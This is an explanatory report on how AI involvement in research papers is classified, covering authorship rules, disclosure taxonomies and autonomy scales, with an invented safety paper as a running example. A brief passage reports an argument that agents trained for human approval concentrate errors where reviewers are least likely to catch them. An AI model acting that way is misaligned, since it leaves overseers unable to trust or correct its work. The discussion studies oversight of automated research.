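# AI involvement in research papers, from language editing to autonomous authorship, and which level to count as AI-authored

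## The stages of a research paper and two meanings of authorship

AI involvement in a research paper is the part of the work behind it that AI systems did. These systems are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a code interpreter or web search to carry out a task in many steps. They may do very little, such as correcting the grammar of a finished draft, or nearly everything. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, mentions one system that generated complete papers for roughly 15 dollars each and another that produced 100 papers in a 228-hour run.

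### The work behind an empirical paper

An empirical machine-learning paper, one that reports experiments, goes through seven stages: idea, design, code, running experiments, analysis, writing, and checking. Kong and colleagues count eight stages, including literature review, peer review, and making posters and videos. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses four and includes coding in experiment design. The exact division matters little as long as it distinguishes the kinds of work that an AI might do separately.

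Take an invented paper that asks whether a chatbot trained to agree with its users also becomes less willing to admit its own mistakes.

**Idea.** Someone has to think of that question, check whether anybody has already answered it, and decide that it is worth the time. A model can search the literature, or list twenty candidate questions for the researcher to choose from. It can also rank them. Chan and colleagues point to an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), in some cases more accurately than human experts. People still seem to add a great deal at this stage, though. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how humans direct research agents in making new benchmarks, and found the human role pivotal, particularly in ideation. Kong and colleagues add that models' ideas often turn out weaker once someone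 implements them.

**Design.** The team decides which models to train, what data to use, and what to compare the models with. For instance, it needs a second chatbot with some other kind of extra training to tell whether agreement caused the result. A model can suggest such comparisons or generate the training conversations.

**Code.** AI is widely used to write code. Chan and colleagues cite figures for software in general showing that 47% of developers use AI tools daily and that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. The help ranges from completing a line to writing a whole codebase from a description. Kong and colleagues note that a generated program can run without errors but implement a different algorithm from the one intended.

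**Running experiments** can be as simple as pressing a key, but with a large model it means spreading the job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Chan and colleagues find little data so far on how well AI systems help with that. An agent can already repeat the whole research cycle on small experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried again.

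**Analysis.** Researchers turn raw results into tables, plots and a claim. A model may save researchers a few hours by drawing the plots, or it may look for patterns across runs. It may also write the interpretation, which determines what the paper claims.

**Writing.** AI involvement ranges more widely at this stage than at any other. Kong and colleagues list correcting grammar, helping with citations, drafting sections and generating the full text.

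In the **checking** stage, somebody reruns the code, traces the paper's numbers back to the logs and answers the reviewers. Models do some of this too, although automated reviews can be coherent but too lenient, according to Kong and colleagues. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI takes over other stages, human work could shift towards verifying that the experiments are sound.

A team may repeat stages. When a reviewer asks for one more comparison, the team goes back to design and code, so a paper may pass through the same stage three times, once with an agent and twice without.

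### The five usual steps

People who talk about AI involvement usually compress all this into a spectrum, from the least to the most:

1. **Language polishing:** the AI corrects or smooths text that humans wrote.
2. **Code writing:** the AI writes some or all of the programs.
3. **Running experiments:** an agent launches the runs, deals with errors and collects the results.
4. **Generating ideas:** the AI supplies the question, the hypothesis or the method.
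5. **End-to-end production:** the AI carries out every stage, from the idea to the finished text.

*Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists nearly the same series: proofreading, drafting code, generating hypotheses and, in emerging cases, doing the research end to end. The order matches a common intuition that punctuation matters little to a paper and ideas matter most. It also roughly matches the findings on reliability of Kong and colleagues, who judge AI strong on structured tasks that are easy to check from outside, but fragile on novel ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgement.

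But a paper can use AI at a higher level on the list without using it at the lower ones. A language model might propose the question about agreeable chatbots in reply to a prompt that took five minutes to write, and three researchers might then spend four months doing everything else without AI. That paper would rank at "generating ideas", even though AI did none of the polishing, coding or experiments. If the researchers instead thought of the question themselves and had an agent write all the code and run all the experiments, the paper would rank lower, although the AI did far more of the labour. This ranking may suit someone interested in where scientific ideas come from, but someone interested in how much human work AI has replaced would want it reversed. Real papers can be divided in similar ways. Some mathematics papers, for example, have content that came from an AI and text written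 by humans.

The five steps are therefore useful as names for kinds of use, and much less so as a measuring rod.

### Who answers for a paper and who produced it

The word "author" can mean either the party accountable for a paper, who must reply when a reader finds an error, or the party that produced it. Among human researchers these are mostly the same people, and the known exceptions, such as ghost authors who do much of the work and go unnamed, count as abuses. With AI, the party that produces a paper is routinely different from the party accountable for it.

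The most explicit rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which offers its criteria for use by all journals. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author must meet every one of them:

- a substantial contribution to conceiving or designing the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting its data;
- writing the paper, or critically revising its substance;
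- approving the final version;
- agreeing to answer for the whole, so that questions about accuracy or integrity get a proper investigation.

People produce a paper by contributing to the research and writing it, and take accountability for it by approving it and answering for its content. Someone who only edits the language or provides general supervision of the research group receives an acknowledgement, not authorship.

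An AI system could satisfy the conditions on contribution and writing, but ICMJE excludes it from authorship because it cannot take responsibility for the work. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, nobody should list chatbots and other AI-assisted tools as authors, because these tools cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. ICMJE (2026) kept this reason when it revised its recommendations in January and added a section on AI in publishing. Humans are responsible for whatever they submit. They must also disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, and failure to do so may in some circumstances count as misconduct. The disclosure in the paper is called the AI-use statement.

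The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers on misconduct, reaches the same conclusion and adds a legal argument. COPE (2023) wrote that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences. COPE's page history shows no revision of that statement since February 2023. COPE published a new Code of Conduct in the summer of 2026, and its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that the code deliberately has no separate provision on AI. She said that specific references might have gone out of date before publication, and that existing principles such as transparency, integrity and accountability cover the issue. However, COPE's revised retraction guidelines name undisclosed AI involvement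 among the forms of misrepresentation for which a journal should retract a paper, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

None of these reasons depends on how much the AI did. Caparelli Piochi lists as obstacles that an AI system cannot sign a copyright transfer, testify in an integrity investigation, suffer professional sanctions or respond to criticism after publication. These obstacles would apply equally to a system that fixed two typing errors and to one that made the discovery. Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) write in *Project Rachel* that under present policy an AI may assist but cannot be an author, "even if it does 99% of the work".

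If a person types a one-line request, an agent does the rest and the person approves the result, it is doubtful that the person has made a substantial contribution to any part of the work. Under the rules, the AI cannot be an author, and on a strict reading the human does not qualify either. ICMJE still holds humans responsible for the submission, but that does not determine who, if anyone, wrote the paper. Monperrus and colleagues want to rethink authorship to separate entities that can contribute intellectually from those that can bear responsibility. Caparelli Piochi would keep AI off the author list, but warns that a ban with no other way to credit the AI gives researchers a motive to hide what it did.

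### Why the byline is no guide

The byline, the list of names under the title, therefore cannot show how much an AI did. Journals that follow these rules will print only human names whether an AI polished the grammar or an agent produced the paper from start to finish. The byline is also a poor record of what each human did. ICMJE concedes that authorship "does not communicate what contributions qualified an individual to be an author", and encourages journals to publish a description of who did what.

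The exceptions, papers that list an AI as an author, don't help much either. An AI may be listed because the venue requires it, as the Agents4Science conference did for first authors. An AI author can also look human. Monperrus and colleagues invented a scholar named Rachel So, generated more than ten papers under her name in 2025, and put them on an ordinary web server because journals and preprint servers would have refused them. Each paper stated that she was an "AI scientist", but her Google Scholar profile did not. In August 2025 the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited her to review a manuscript, apparently unaware that she was an AI. This is a single case observed for a short time, but it shows that an editor can read a name and miss the disclosure.

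Many publishers now ask what each person contributed, usually in the format of CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, which became a formal American standard in 2022. *CRediT role descriptors*, from NISO, the standards body that maintains the taxonomy, defines 14 roles. Several correspond closely to the stages above: conceptualization, methodology, software, investigation (performing the experiments), formal analysis, validation, and two kinds of writing, the original draft and its review and editing. Others, such as funding acquisition and supervision, don't correspond to a particular stage. One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one. NISO's *For researchers* says that a journal may also ask whether someone's contribution was "lead", "equal" or "supporting", though this is not part of the standard. NISO insists that CRediT describes contributions and does not decide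 who is an author, so it is closer to the production sense of authorship. However, its entries are still people, so a researcher credited with "software" may have typed every character of the program, or may have asked an AI agent for it and read none of it.

### Why anyone counts AI-authored safety papers

People who count "AI-authored" papers use "authored" to mean "produced". Interest in counting them is strongest in AI safety research, the technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. This field includes alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and testing for dangerous capabilities.

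Automation here means that AI does research work in place of humans. Its degree varies from stage to stage. Chan and colleagues describe a range from AI that only generates hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do all of the research.

People count AI-authored papers because they worry about which research AI will speed up first. In the scariest scenarios of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, large amounts of fast AI labour go into making AI more capable, while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. A forum post, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, tries to estimate the order. Its author rated five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for work that AI could accelerate more easily. Safety averaged 5.21 and capabilities 6.45. Much of the gap comes from feedback, because researchers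 can measure improvements in training efficiency (9.12 on that factor) but rarely in alignment theory (1.38). The figures are rough. They come from about a week's thought and partly from chatbots' ratings, and the author warns that they depend heavily on the chosen weights. The author also considered prediction markets on the subject, but found it hard to write questions with clear enough criteria for settling them.

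Better data on AI's role in research would help, but little exists. Chan and colleagues write that existing evidence comes mainly from capability benchmarks, which show what AI could do in a test and may not reflect how far it has taken over actual research. They also write that it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. They propose 14 metrics, from staff surveys to the share of spending that goes to computing. None of them is a count of papers, and many need a company's cooperation. Outsiders can count papers because they are public, but the count misses whatever a company keeps to itself. How to act on such a number is a separate question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that Anthropic and OpenAI both report metrics of their own automation, but that neither has proposed a value at which these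 would trigger limits.

A rising count would not show that AI was becoming safer, either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training agents for human approval concentrates their errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Agents that share weights and training data may also repeat one another's mistakes, so many agreeing papers can be weaker evidence than they appear. The paper also sketches how the division of labour might change. At first, agents would optimise against alignment metrics and build test environments, while humans set the direction and weighed the evidence. Later, agents would invent the research paradigms, and humans would evaluate the results much as a funding body evaluates the results of a grant. Under present journal rules, papers from both periods would name humans as authors, so readers could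 distinguish them only by checking whether humans or AI did each stage of the work.

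## Describing AI use by task

If readers have to check who did each stage of a paper, authors can start by listing the tasks they gave to AI. Several groups have drawn up standard task lists for AI-use statements. The lists do not rank the tasks, so drafting counts no more than translation. They differ mostly in how much of the research they cover, and some cover none of it.

### Lists for preparing the manuscript

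STM, the trade association of scientific, technical and medical publishers, set up a working group in 2024 with members from Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, Taylor & Francis and several other publishers. The result, STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), appeared in its final form that September. It has nine classes:

- refining, correcting, editing or formatting the manuscript to make its language clearer;
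- writing or drafting manuscript content;
- translating the manuscript for publication;
- making or editing images that serve only as illustrations;
- refining or formatting the data that the manuscript reports;
- making or editing visualisations of research data or results;
- refining or formatting the code that the manuscript reports;
- helping to gather references;
- presenting AI-generated content as though it were original data or results from a non-machine source.

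The last of these is fabrication, and STM's guidelines of 2023 recommend that publishers prohibit it.

The language-refinement class includes spelling and grammar checkers and similar tools, such as those built into Microsoft 365, as long as humans wrote most of the text. It excludes generating text from a prompt, generating summaries, and analysing or summarising documents as part of the research. Using AI to significantly expand or rewrite a passage counts as drafting. This boundary matters because, under the 2023 guidelines, authors need not disclose language refinement. But STM does not define "significantly", so an author who pasted in a rough paragraph and got back a smooth one could defend either classification.

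The classification covers only uses of AI on the manuscript. The code class, for instance, applies when an AI tool makes a program easier to read without changing what it does. STM explicitly excludes all uses of AI in the research itself, including generating new code for it. STM lets each publisher decide which uses to permit and which ones authors must declare. The classification has no entry for who checked the AI's work. Schoenenberger, McNeice and van Rossum, three members of the group, expect to revise the classification as AI develops.

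CEUR-WS, which publishes computer science workshop proceedings, has a list with the same limits. *GenAI Usage Taxonomy* (Salatino, Fornari and Zdravkovic, 2024) defines 13 roles for generative AI: drafting content, generating images, translating text, generating a literature review, paraphrasing and rewording, improving writing style, drafting the abstract, checking grammar and spelling, detecting plagiarism, managing citations, helping with formatting, simulating peer review, and enhancing content. Authors name their tools and the roles in a declaration above the references.

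None of the 13 roles covers code or experiments. The closest to a research contribution is content enhancement, in which the AI suggests content or research that could strengthen the argument. In plagiarism detection and simulated peer review, the AI checks the paper. *Policy on AI-Assisting Tools* (Salatino, Fornari and Zdravkovic, 2024) includes a sample declaration with one general sentence on human checks of the AI's work, in which the authors state that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed". Anyone who copies the sample makes the same claim without identifying who reviewed what.

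### Lists that include the research

*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)*, by Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025), divides research into broad stages and each stage into specific tasks. It is modelled partly on existing taxonomies of human contributions, such as CRediT. The form that authors fill in, the *GAIDeT Declaration Generator*, has eight categories: conceptualization, literature review, methodology, software development and automation, data management, writing and editing, ethics review, and supervision.

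*Why universities must lead on honest AI disclosure* (Times Higher Education, 2025) gives examples of the tasks. Methodology includes research design and the selection of methods; data management includes collecting, validating, analysing and visualising data; and writing and editing ranges from proofreading to generating text and formulating conclusions. The sample declaration includes code generation. Together these cover nearly every stage of an empirical paper. Running experiments is hard to classify, since an author could plausibly list it under software and automation or under data collection.

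GAIDeT includes guidance on human review but does not show that the review took place. According to Berdyansk State Pedagogical University's *Transparency of AI in science* (2025), the taxonomy specifies for each type of task whether AI can do part of it and how much human oversight it needs. This guidance is the same for every paper. The form asks who delegated the tasks, which model they used and which tasks they delegated. It has a box for comments but no field for who checked the output. The standard declaration still says all the delegated tasks were done "under full human supervision". CUNY AI Lab's *AI Use Disclosure*, an adaptation for the City University of New York, includes the same assurance with the instructions for choosing tasks, before the author has selected any. The taxonomy's authors concede in Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT* that it cannot guarantee verification.

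The word "delegation" also implies that a human decided what the AI should do. That describes a researcher asking a chatbot to clean a dataset, but it fits poorly when an agent receives a one-line request and picks the method. A paper that AI produced end to end would have nearly every box ticked, followed by the same sentence about full supervision.

A common standard may replace these separate lists. In *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) propose 18 categories, including idea generation, hypothesis development, study design, data collection, data creation, computer code, quantitative analysis, drafting and translation. Their team includes people who worked on the STM classification and on GAIDeT. According to *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026), consultation on the categories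 runs until October 2026, and work on a draft "Vancouver Standard" follows from late 2026 into early 2027.

It is still undecided whether that standard will record human checks. Participants in the team's sessions at the World Conference on Research Integrity in May ranked verification of AI outputs as the greatest risk. The consultation document of Weaver and colleagues offers sample wordings that range from a general assurance to a statement that Author A reran all the analyses and Author B compared the AI's interpretations with earlier studies. A reader could learn who checked what only from wordings like the second. Some of the people consulted consider that much documentation excessive.

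### Describing each passage

A tick on a task checklist applies to the whole paper, although an AI may have written one section and contributed nothing to the next. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) therefore describes AI use by passage, which can be anything from the whole document to a paragraph, a table or a fragment of code. Xexéo, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, argues that "no single scale can capture the relevant distinctions", so he uses several together and calls them facets.

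The core description has three facets. Form is how the passage's wording and structure changed after the first version, generation is how the passage originated, and evaluation is how thoroughly anyone reviewed it. Three optional facets cover why the author used AI (intent), who directed the process (control) and whether others could reconstruct it (traceability).

| Facet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
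|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form (F) | no change | spelling and punctuation | grammar | local style | restructuring | |
| Generation (G) | human-written | AI completes phrases | simple prompt | detailed prompt | iterative conversation | multi-step pipeline |
| Evaluation (E) | no review | automated review only | partial human review | full human review | multi-stage or independent validation | |
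| Intent (I) | none or unspecified | correcting language | transforming existing text | generating new text | conceptual support | |
| Control (C) | fully human | AI under narrow constraints | guided interaction | AI-dominant, human selects or approves | largely autonomous | |
| Traceability (T) | no record | informal notes | prompts or excerpts | full logs and drafts | independently verifiable | |

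If an author generated a paragraph with a detailed prompt and someone read it in full without changing it, it would be F0, G3, E3. If nobody had read it, the last code would be E0 instead. This is the only scheme here with a graded record of human review. It records how thorough the review was, but not who did it unless the author names the reviewer in the optional notes on evidence.

Separating the facets prevents some common confusions, such as assuming that a polished text has been reviewed, or judging from the length of a conversation whether the human was in charge. It also requires more decisions from the author, and Xexéo warns of fatigue, inconsistency and false precision. He wrote his own paper in a long conversation with an AI system and classified it as F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, but he gives its traceability as T2 in one place and T3 in another. By his definition, E3 means that a human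 reviewed the entire passage, but he justifies it by saying that he fully reviewed the conceptual structure and main claims, which could be less than the entire text. If he wavers over his own paper, other people will probably disagree more. He presents the scheme as untested and asks for studies of whether different annotators would reach the same result.

### One safety paper under every scheme

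Consider again the invented study of whether a chatbot trained to agree with its users becomes less willing to admit mistakes. Suppose three researchers think of the question, design the comparisons, analyse the results and write most of the paper. An AI agent writes and runs the training and test programs and collects the results. A language model drafts the related-work and methods sections from detailed prompts. One researcher reads both drafts line by line and improves the style. Another reads the test program, but nobody reads the training program.

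| Scheme | The two drafted sections | The agent's code | The agent's runs | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | writing or drafting content | no class | no class | not recorded |
| Salatino and colleagues (CEUR-WS) | drafting content, perhaps also generating a literature review | no role | no role | general sentence in the sample declaration |
| Suchikova and colleagues (GAIDeT) | writing and editing | software development and automation | unclear: automation or data collection | "full human supervision" |
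| Weaver and colleagues (proposed standard) | drafting the manuscript | computer code | data collection or data creation | undecided |
| Xexéo | F3, G3, E3 | G5, E2 | no passage to describe | level of review, no names |

Under the STM and CEUR-WS lists, this paper looks the same as one whose authors did all the research themselves and had a chatbot draft two sections. The disclosure omits the agent's work, which is most of what the AI did, even though the authors answered every item truthfully.

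A disclosure under GAIDeT or the proposed standard would again cover the code. But the GAIDeT declaration would also state that supervision was full, even though the researchers could have missed an error in the training program. They could correct that statement in the comments box if they thought to do so.

Xexéo's scheme captures the uneven checking, with E3 for the prose and E2 for the code. G5 is the natural level for the code because it includes workflows in which the AI uses tools. The definition of form doesn't settle whether a human's edits to an AI draft count, so F0 would be as defensible as F3 for the two sections. The scheme also doesn't record who ran the experiments. An author can label the results table as a passage, but that label only describes how somebody produced the table.

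A single label for the whole paper would be worse. Xexéo treats such a label as a summary of the dominant production process. On that reading the paper is G0, fully human-authored, because humans wrote most of the text, even though an agent ran every experiment.

Disclosures of AI use by task also don't always show what humans contributed. An empty conceptualization box on the GAIDeT form suggests that humans had the idea, but the STM list has no such box, so readers can't draw the same inference from it. A missing statement could mean that the authors used no AI, thought their use too minor to mention, hid it, or never considered the matter. Weaver and colleagues are therefore asking whether journals should require authors with nothing to disclose to say so explicitly.

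### Ticking tasks for disclosure

Task lists work fairly well for disclosure. The invented paper's author can truthfully tick "code generation" without deciding whether the agent did 40% or 70% of the research. Weaver and colleagues considered a numerical minimum for disclosure and rejected it because there is no clear way to calculate what proportion of the research outcomes AI tools influenced. They propose disclosure whenever AI substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Spellchecking and formatting would generally not need disclosure, though many minor uses could together be worth disclosing.

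The International Science Council's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2026) compares four approaches to disclosing AI use. It finds that a single badge cannot show which tasks the AI did, free-form statements are hard to compare, and a toolkit from IBM handles only one AI tool per statement. Structured lists with room for description work better, though they take some effort from researchers and institutions. Some people have proposed that authors publish all their prompts. In the interview *Taxonomy of Delegation* (Pinter and Suchikova, 2025), Suchikova answers that there may be hundreds of prompts, that they may contain confidential material, and that they would not reproduce the output without the exact state of the system. She adds that tasks stay recognisable even as tools change.

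These are reasons to expect a task list to help, but there is less evidence that it does. By September 2025 a few Ukrainian journals had tried GAIDeT. Suchikova suggested judging its success after a year by whether at least 80% of a journal's submissions had valid declarations and whether editors asked fewer questions about exactly what the AI did. She reported no results for either measure, and the abstract of the GAIDeT paper leaves empirical validation to future work.

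Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* makes a more basic criticism, that GAIDeT equates a standardised declaration with taking responsibility. On this view, handing a task to AI is a decision about method, and researchers should have to explain why they trust the system with it. A reply under the post defends GAIDeT as infrastructure for recording what people delegated, not for judging whether they should have. That seems a fair defence of the task boxes, but it does not cover the ready-made sentence about full supervision, which is a claim about conduct that the form does nothing to establish.

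### Why the lists do not produce a count

Counting AI-authored papers requires a yes or no for each paper, which usually means ranking papers by how much AI was involved and choosing a cut-off. A list of the tasks AI performed doesn't rank papers. If an AI supplied the hypothesis for one paper and wrote the code for another, the list doesn't show which paper involved more AI.

Counting the ticks doesn't help, because the total depends on how finely the list divides each kind of work. A team that uses AI only to tidy a finished manuscript could tick five of the 13 roles in the CEUR-WS taxonomy: grammar and spelling, paraphrasing, writing style, citation management and formatting. The paper on agreeable chatbots would get only one or two ticks, even though an agent ran its experiments. A tick also covers any amount of a task, so "code generation" could mean one plotting script or the whole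 codebase.

Each of Xexéo's facets has ordered levels, but the facets do not combine into a single ranking. A passage that a human wrote and an AI then restructured (F4, G0) is higher on one facet and lower on the other than a passage that an AI generated and nobody edited (F0, G4). Adding the values would make the comparison worse, because high values for generation and control mean more AI involvement, while a high value for evaluation usually means more human work.

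An earlier version of the CEUR-WS policy sorted AI assistance into three levels: insignificant, quotation and substantial. Under the policy in force since January 2025, authors instead list the AI tools they used and the tools' roles. The new declarations are more specific, but readers now have to work out from the roles which papers used AI substantially.

The threshold for AI authorship can be a set of required tasks, with no ranking among them. A paper counts as AI-authored if an AI did every task in the set, so nobody has to decide whether ideas outrank code. Reported tasks can still be put in order afterward. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) sorts 159 AI-use statements into four levels, from writing to agent, based on the most that the AI did.

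The reply is sound, but the difficulty is now in choosing R. The invented paper counts as AI-authored if R consists of writing the code and running the experiments, but not if R also includes the analysis. If R includes the idea, a paper doesn't count even when a human only typed a one-sentence question and an agent did everything else, which many people would find absurd. Whoever chooses R must still judge which human contributions are large enough to stop a paper from being AI-authored.

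The set must also consist of tasks on the list. Nobody can apply "the AI ran the experiments" to declarations based on the STM or CEUR-WS lists. GAIDeT and the proposed global standard come closer to covering this, but someone would have to decide which task includes experiments and how much of a task the AI must do before the author ticks it. The global standard will at first apply only to peer-reviewed articles, so a count based on it would miss papers posted online without peer review.

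## Rating AI involvement by level

Unlike a list of tasks, a scale of ordered levels lets readers compare how much AI different papers involved. Three scales are especially relevant to papers about AI. At the conference Agents4Science, authors reported what share of each stage the AI had done. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, published a rubric for how far AI has taken over a task from humans. Caparelli Piochi's ICML poster has four levels, each with its own form of credit.

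### The Agents4Science checklist

Under the rules of Agents4Science, held online on 22 October 2025, the AI had to be the primary contributor, comparable to the sole first author of an ordinary paper. It was expected to do the coding, figures and writing, while humans could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback. Work done mainly by humans was not eligible.

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues report 315 submissions in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete, and three language models reviewed the other 253. Human experts then assessed the 79 papers that the models scored at least 4 out of 6 on average, and the programme committee accepted 48. Press figures differ slightly. Science News gives 314 submissions in *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025), and David Powers, a computer scientist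 who attended, gives 254 reviewed papers in Scimex's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers* (2025).

Every submission included a checklist on which the authors gave each of four stages a letter rating. The midpoints in the last column are useful for calculations but are not part of the checklist.

| Rating | Human share | AI share | Midpoint (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | at least 95% | up to 5% | 2.5% |
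| B | 50–95% | 5–50% | 27.5% |
| C | 5–50% | 50–95% | 72.5% |
| D | up to 5% | at least 95% | 97.5% |

The completed checklist in *LECTOR* (2025), a paper about software for learning vocabulary, shows how the form defines the stages:

- hypothesis development, which includes the background research and who proposed the idea;
- experimental design and implementation, which includes the coding and the execution of the experiments;
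- analysis of data and interpretation of results;
- writing, which includes figures, layout and the paper's narrative as well as the text.

The second item combines design, coding and running experiments, which an AI can do separately. If humans choose every comparison and an agent writes and runs all the programs, the authors have to average the human and AI work into one letter, probably B or C. No letter covers checking, and a fifth item, which asks what limitations the authors found in the AI, is not rated.

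The letters for *LECTOR* are C, D, D, D. According to its authors, humans supplied an initial research direction and some existing papers, and AI did the rest of the hypothesis development. AI also designed, coded and ran the experiments, while humans only checked that it kept to the research objectives. Humans reviewed and verified the analysis, and did the parts of the writing that AI could not manage after several attempts.

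Across all submissions, the most common pattern was D at every stage (23.3%). About another third had a mixture of C and D, so 56.7% of submissions in total reported an AI majority at all four stages. AI did more of the work in the later stages. According to Powers, who copied most of the organisers' slides, the share of submissions rated D rose steadily from less than a third for hypothesis development to almost half for data analysis and over half for writing. Bianchi and colleagues describe the same trend.

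Only 14.9% of accepted papers had D throughout, which Bianchi and colleagues take as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input. The share with an AI majority at every stage, 55.3%, was almost the same as among submissions. These percentages correspond to 7 and 26 papers out of 47, so one of the 48 accepted papers probably had no usable ratings. If accepted papers had matched the submissions, about 11 would have had D throughout instead of 7. A difference of four papers could easily be chance, so the evidence that better work involved more human input is thin.

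### Epoch AI's rubric

Epoch's rubric is part of a proposal for tracking the automation of AI research. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its tasks for computer scientists are too broad to show which parts of AI research a machine could do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists over sixty narrower tasks at leading AI companies, such as catching problems in a training run while it is still going. It rates how far current AI automates each one:

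| Rating | What the AI does | What humans do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | adds nothing | everything |
| 1: marginal | is occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming or polishing | work as they did before |
| 2: assists | meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task | mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3: collaborates | does large chunks under close direction | make the decisions and put the pieces together |
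| 4: leads | completes most of the task end to end from a high-level request | supervise, correct the course and approve the outputs |
| 5: autonomous | does the task end to end | little or nothing |

Work at level 4 is AI-led. Anthropic later used the rubric on its own research.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the agreeable chatbot from the earlier example has become less willing to admit mistakes. The same model could produce the same plots for her at level 3, 4 or 5, but her involvement would differ. If she specifies each plot, looks at it and decides what to examine next, the analysis is at level 3. If she asks the question once, receives a finished analysis and requests one more comparison before approving it, it is at level 4. At level 5, the analysis would go into the paper with almost no input from her.

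The rubric rates a task as the industry as a whole does it. Applying it to one paper means rating each stage separately, based on what is known about how the team worked. Epoch's ratings are only the judgement of the post's three authors, Denain, Kwon and Ho, who call this way of rating "quite subjective" and invite corrections. Epoch AI states in a notice on the newsletter version that such posts represent their authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's.

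### Four levels with a form of credit

Caparelli Piochi developed his scale to decide how a paper should acknowledge AI. He objects that current policies treat a grammar check and an autonomous hypothesis generator alike, since both are disclosed only as "AI used".

| Level | Autonomy | Intellectual contribution | Example | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tool | none; humans direct everything | carries out specified computations | AlphaFold predicting protein structures | citation or mention in the methods section |
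| 2: assistant | low; AI suggests, humans decide | curates, filters or generates candidates | a language model used for brainstorming | acknowledgement with details of the model |
| 3: collaborator | medium; humans validate | generates hypotheses and designs experiments | AI co-scientists | structured statement of the AI's contribution |
| 4: autonomous discoverer | high; independent research from end to end | supplies the core findings | autonomous laboratories | mandatory AI contributor section and a statement of human accountability |

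He thinks the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is the one that matters. For papers at level 3 and above, he would require a section that identifies the AI system, its role, its known limitations and how humans validated its work. He would also have named people take responsibility for specific parts of the paper. If nobody can explain how the AI reached a finding, the authors would still be responsible for the tests they used to validate it and for their decision to publish.

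Even if an autonomous system solved a major open problem, Caparelli Piochi would give authorship to the humans and describe the AI in the contributor section. He compares this to awarding a prize to the people who built a telescope rather than to the telescope.

The scale assumes that autonomy, intellectual contribution and the opacity of the AI's reasoning increase together, but often they don't. A chatbot that proposes a paper's central hypothesis in one reply has made a level 3 contribution with level 2 autonomy. An agent that writes and runs all the code for human-designed experiments arguably only carries out specified computations, which would make it a level 1 tool even if it did most of the labour. The four levels therefore work best for deciding how to credit an idea, and are a poor measure of how much human work the AI replaced.

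### How much the AI did and who directed it

The Agents4Science letters measure the share of the work that the AI did, while Epoch's numbers depend mainly on who directed the work. A paper's two ratings can differ because directing AI can take very little time. For example, choosing one of ten proposed questions takes a minute and determines what the next month of work is about.

One of the three winning papers at Agents4Science studied AI agents in a simulated job market. Silvia Terragni, a machine-learning engineer at Upwork, told Science News that she described to ChatGPT the kinds of problems her company deals with and asked it for paper ideas. One of those ideas became the paper. Its authors rated every stage C or D, so by their account AI did most of the hypothesis development. On Epoch's rubric, a strict rater would give this stage a 3, because a human chose the subject area and picked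 the idea. A more lenient rater could give it a 4, treating the prompt as a high-level request and the choice of idea as an approval.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an AI safety paper from the same conference. Its team built six agents to take a research idea from conception to publication with as little human help as possible. The resulting paper was about detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The team calls it "only 95% autonomous" because people still selected the ideas, prompted the agents during execution and toned down overoptimistic claims. As a share of the work, 95% falls exactly on the border between C and D, but the 5% done by people included decisions about what to study and how much to claim. On Epoch's rubric, the project as a whole would be a 4 at most, and the execution would drop to a 3 if people prompted the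 agents often enough.

In the checklist for *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025), a study of how people talk about changes between GPT models, the human is a "mentor" who approved or rejected the AI's ideas but contributed little to developing them. The AI designed and coded the whole experiment. This closely matches level 4, as do the second and third stages of *LECTOR*. Neither description fits level 5, even though the AI did nearly all the work.

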